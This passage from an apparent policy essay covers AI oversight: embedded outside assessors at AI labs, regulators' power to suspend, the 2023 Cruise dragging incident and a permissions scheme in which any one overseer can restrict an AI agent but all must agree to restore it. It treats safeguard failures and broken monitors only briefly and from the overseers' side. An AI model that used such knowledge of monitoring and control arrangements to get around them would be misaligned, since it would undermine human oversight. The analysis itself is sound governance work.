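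California may not be able to enforce even a firm promise. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so a promise in its better-known scaling policy is not automatically legally binding. Companies could write a single document instead. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53, and includes a section on updating model reports.

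### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors gained much better access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

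These terms cover access and publication, but do not give any assessor the power to require a downgrade. An assessor could lower its own finding, for instance on the scale of AI Assurance Levels, and the model would keep running with the same permissions.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits the staff's access better than their authority. A bank examiner's agency can order the bank to change what it does, but METR can only report its findings to Anthropic and the public.

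Publication can still influence a company, especially when customers and regulators read the reports. But a delay weakens that influence most just after a failure. If an assessor finds that a monitor is broken but doesn't publish for months, customers will keep relying on it in the meantime. The companies could fix this without giving up control of releases by agreeing to let an assessor announce immediately that it has suspended a finding and give the confidential reasons later.

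### The suspension of Cruise

A regulator with the power to act can also be poorly informed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. It was designed to pull over after a crash for safety, but it had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

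Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed ended with the car's first stop. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

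Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play it in full, but a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging. On either account, the DMV spent 10 days without a fact it needed, and then took 11 more days to act.

The crash undermined the claim that the cars behaved safely after a collision, and Cruise soon recalled 950 of them to change the software. But a software update couldn't restore the DMV's trust in Cruise's own reports, which the meeting had undermined and which supported nearly every other claim about the cars. The order set no end date for the suspension, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before it could return.

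The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. In the running example's terms, it moved the cars from "acts alone" to a tier with a person in charge. The DMV could do this within a day of deciding because nobody may run driverless cars on California's roads without a DMV permit.

The EU's July amendment partly addresses the withholding of facts. It allows the AI Office to close a case in return for binding commitments from a company, and to reopen it if the office's decision rested on "incomplete, incorrect or misleading information". Reopening a case is possible only after someone discovers the missing fact, which in the DMV's case another agency happened to have.

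California issues no comparable permit for developing a frontier model, so the state has nothing to suspend when an AI developer's safeguards fail, though it can sue. On 16 November 2026, it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. As of early December, the court had not decided the case, so the allegation is not yet evidence that the safeguards fell below a legal standard. A judgment may also come long after OpenAI has replaced those safeguards.

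### Easy to lower, harder to restore

The law leaves the company in the running example almost free to choose who decides. The company should let several people lower the agent's permission, each without the others' consent. Suppose the operations manager, the head of security and an outside assessor would each independently recognise a bad check 60% of the time. A bad check would then lead to a restriction 94% of the time if any one of them can act alone, but 22% of the time if all three have to agree.

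This also produces more false alarms. If each of them would wrongly restrict the agent over a good check 5% of the time, the agent loses its powers needlessly in about 14% of cases. That rate is acceptable when a restriction lasts a few days and the company has a tested fallback. It is much harder to accept for a hospital system whose fallback is dangerous. There, the company might let one person restrict the system for a day but require a second person to extend the restriction.

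Restoring a level, by contrast, should require all three people to agree. With the same figures, a single person who wants the agent back would approve a bad check 40% of the time, while all three would approve it about 6% of the time. These calculations assume that the three judge independently. If the assessor sees only the log extracts that the operations manager selects, the company has closer to two independent judges than three.
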